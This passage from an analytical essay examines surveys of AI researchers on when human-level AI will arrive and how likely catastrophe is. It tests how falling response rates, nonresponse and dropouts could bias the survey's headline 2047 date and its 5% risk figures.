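Combining the questions therefore moves the 2023 survey's date 10 to 20 years later than the published 2047, about as large a change as the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This makes reanalyses that favour later dates plausible, and it puts 2047 at the early end of what the respondents said.

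However, researchers still expected human-level AI sooner in each round after 2022, whichever question is used. With equal weights, the same calculation gives 2087 for 2016, 2091 for 2022, 2067 for 2023 and 2058 for 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the combined date moved 33 years earlier, compared with 18 years for the HLMI date.

The steady shift toward earlier dates is also a reason to doubt the forecasts. Forecasters who use all their information well should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier, because they would already have accounted for any revision they expected. Two large revisions in the same direction may only mean that AI progress surprised people twice. But if the dates in the next round are earlier again, the most obvious explanation will be that respondents adjust too slowly.

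### Checking who took part

As the response rate fell from 21% to 10%, it mattered more who didn't answer. When Grace (2024) announced the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader suggested that researchers unconcerned about the risks may never have opened the survey. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys of this kind may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early.

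Grace and colleagues answered these doubts in their 2025 journal paper, and Grace addressed each one in the FAQ, though some of the answers are stronger than others.

They cite a review of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Grace adds that a recent survey of AI researchers, somewhat larger than hers, had a response rate of only 4%. These comparisons show that 15% is normal, but not that it is good enough, since all large surveys could suffer from the same bias.

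The team also looked up public information about people who hadn't responded, to compare how likely different groups were to take part. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely, and those with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

A missing group distorts the results only if it is large and holds different opinions. Women made up about 10% of those invited, so at 66% of the average rate they made up about 6.6% of respondents. Even if their average estimate of some risk were ten percentage points lower than men's, correcting the balance would change the overall figure by only about a third of a point:

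(0.10 − 0.066) × 10 ≈ 0.34

The researchers who had studied in Asia matter more because there are more of them. They expected HLMI sooner and thought extinction more likely, so including more of them would make the survey's forecasts earlier and more pessimistic, the opposite of what critics suspect.

Another worry had been that busy senior researchers may ignore surveys. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with at least 10,000. But the share was lower among people who had spent longer in the field, falling to 48% for those with 20 years or more. The median for this group was therefore below 5%, which the "little difference" finding omits.

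These checks cover only traits that the team could look up, not opinions about AI. To limit bias in opinions, Grace relies mainly on the vague invitation, although some recipients may have recognised the organisations behind the survey. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were all 8% to 9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

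In 2023, 492 people, or 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering any questions. Grace argues that the possible bias is small, because these people could see at most three pages of questions and only the third mentioned extinction.

The published figures allow a harsher test. Of the 2,704 people who answered the outcome question, 57.8%, or about 1,563, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that all 492 who left would have given it less than 5%. The share would then be

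1,563 / (2,704 + 492) ≈ 49%

and the median would fall just below 5%. This assumption is surely too extreme, since many people must have left because they were busy. Still, the famous 5% has less room for error than a sample of thousands suggests. The finding that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk is much safer, because 49% is still a large minority.

The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but this may overstate how much researchers' worry declined. Only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, a much smaller share than in 2023, and only 559 of the 738 respondents reached and answered this question. If all the others would have given less than 10%, the true share for 2022 was about 36%, and there was no fall. The true share was probably between 36% and 48%.

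In 2024 the team gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands replied. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of present problems. These replies are far too few for an estimate, but they show that some people refuse because of their opinions.

Grace says that bias from people who don't respond is hard to eliminate, and suggests estimating it by paying some respondents much more than $50. If a randomly chosen group were offered $500, for example, many more of them would presumably answer, including people with no interest in the subject. A large difference between their answers and everyone else's would show that the ordinary sample was biased. A small difference would be better evidence for the 5% figure than any check the team has made so far.
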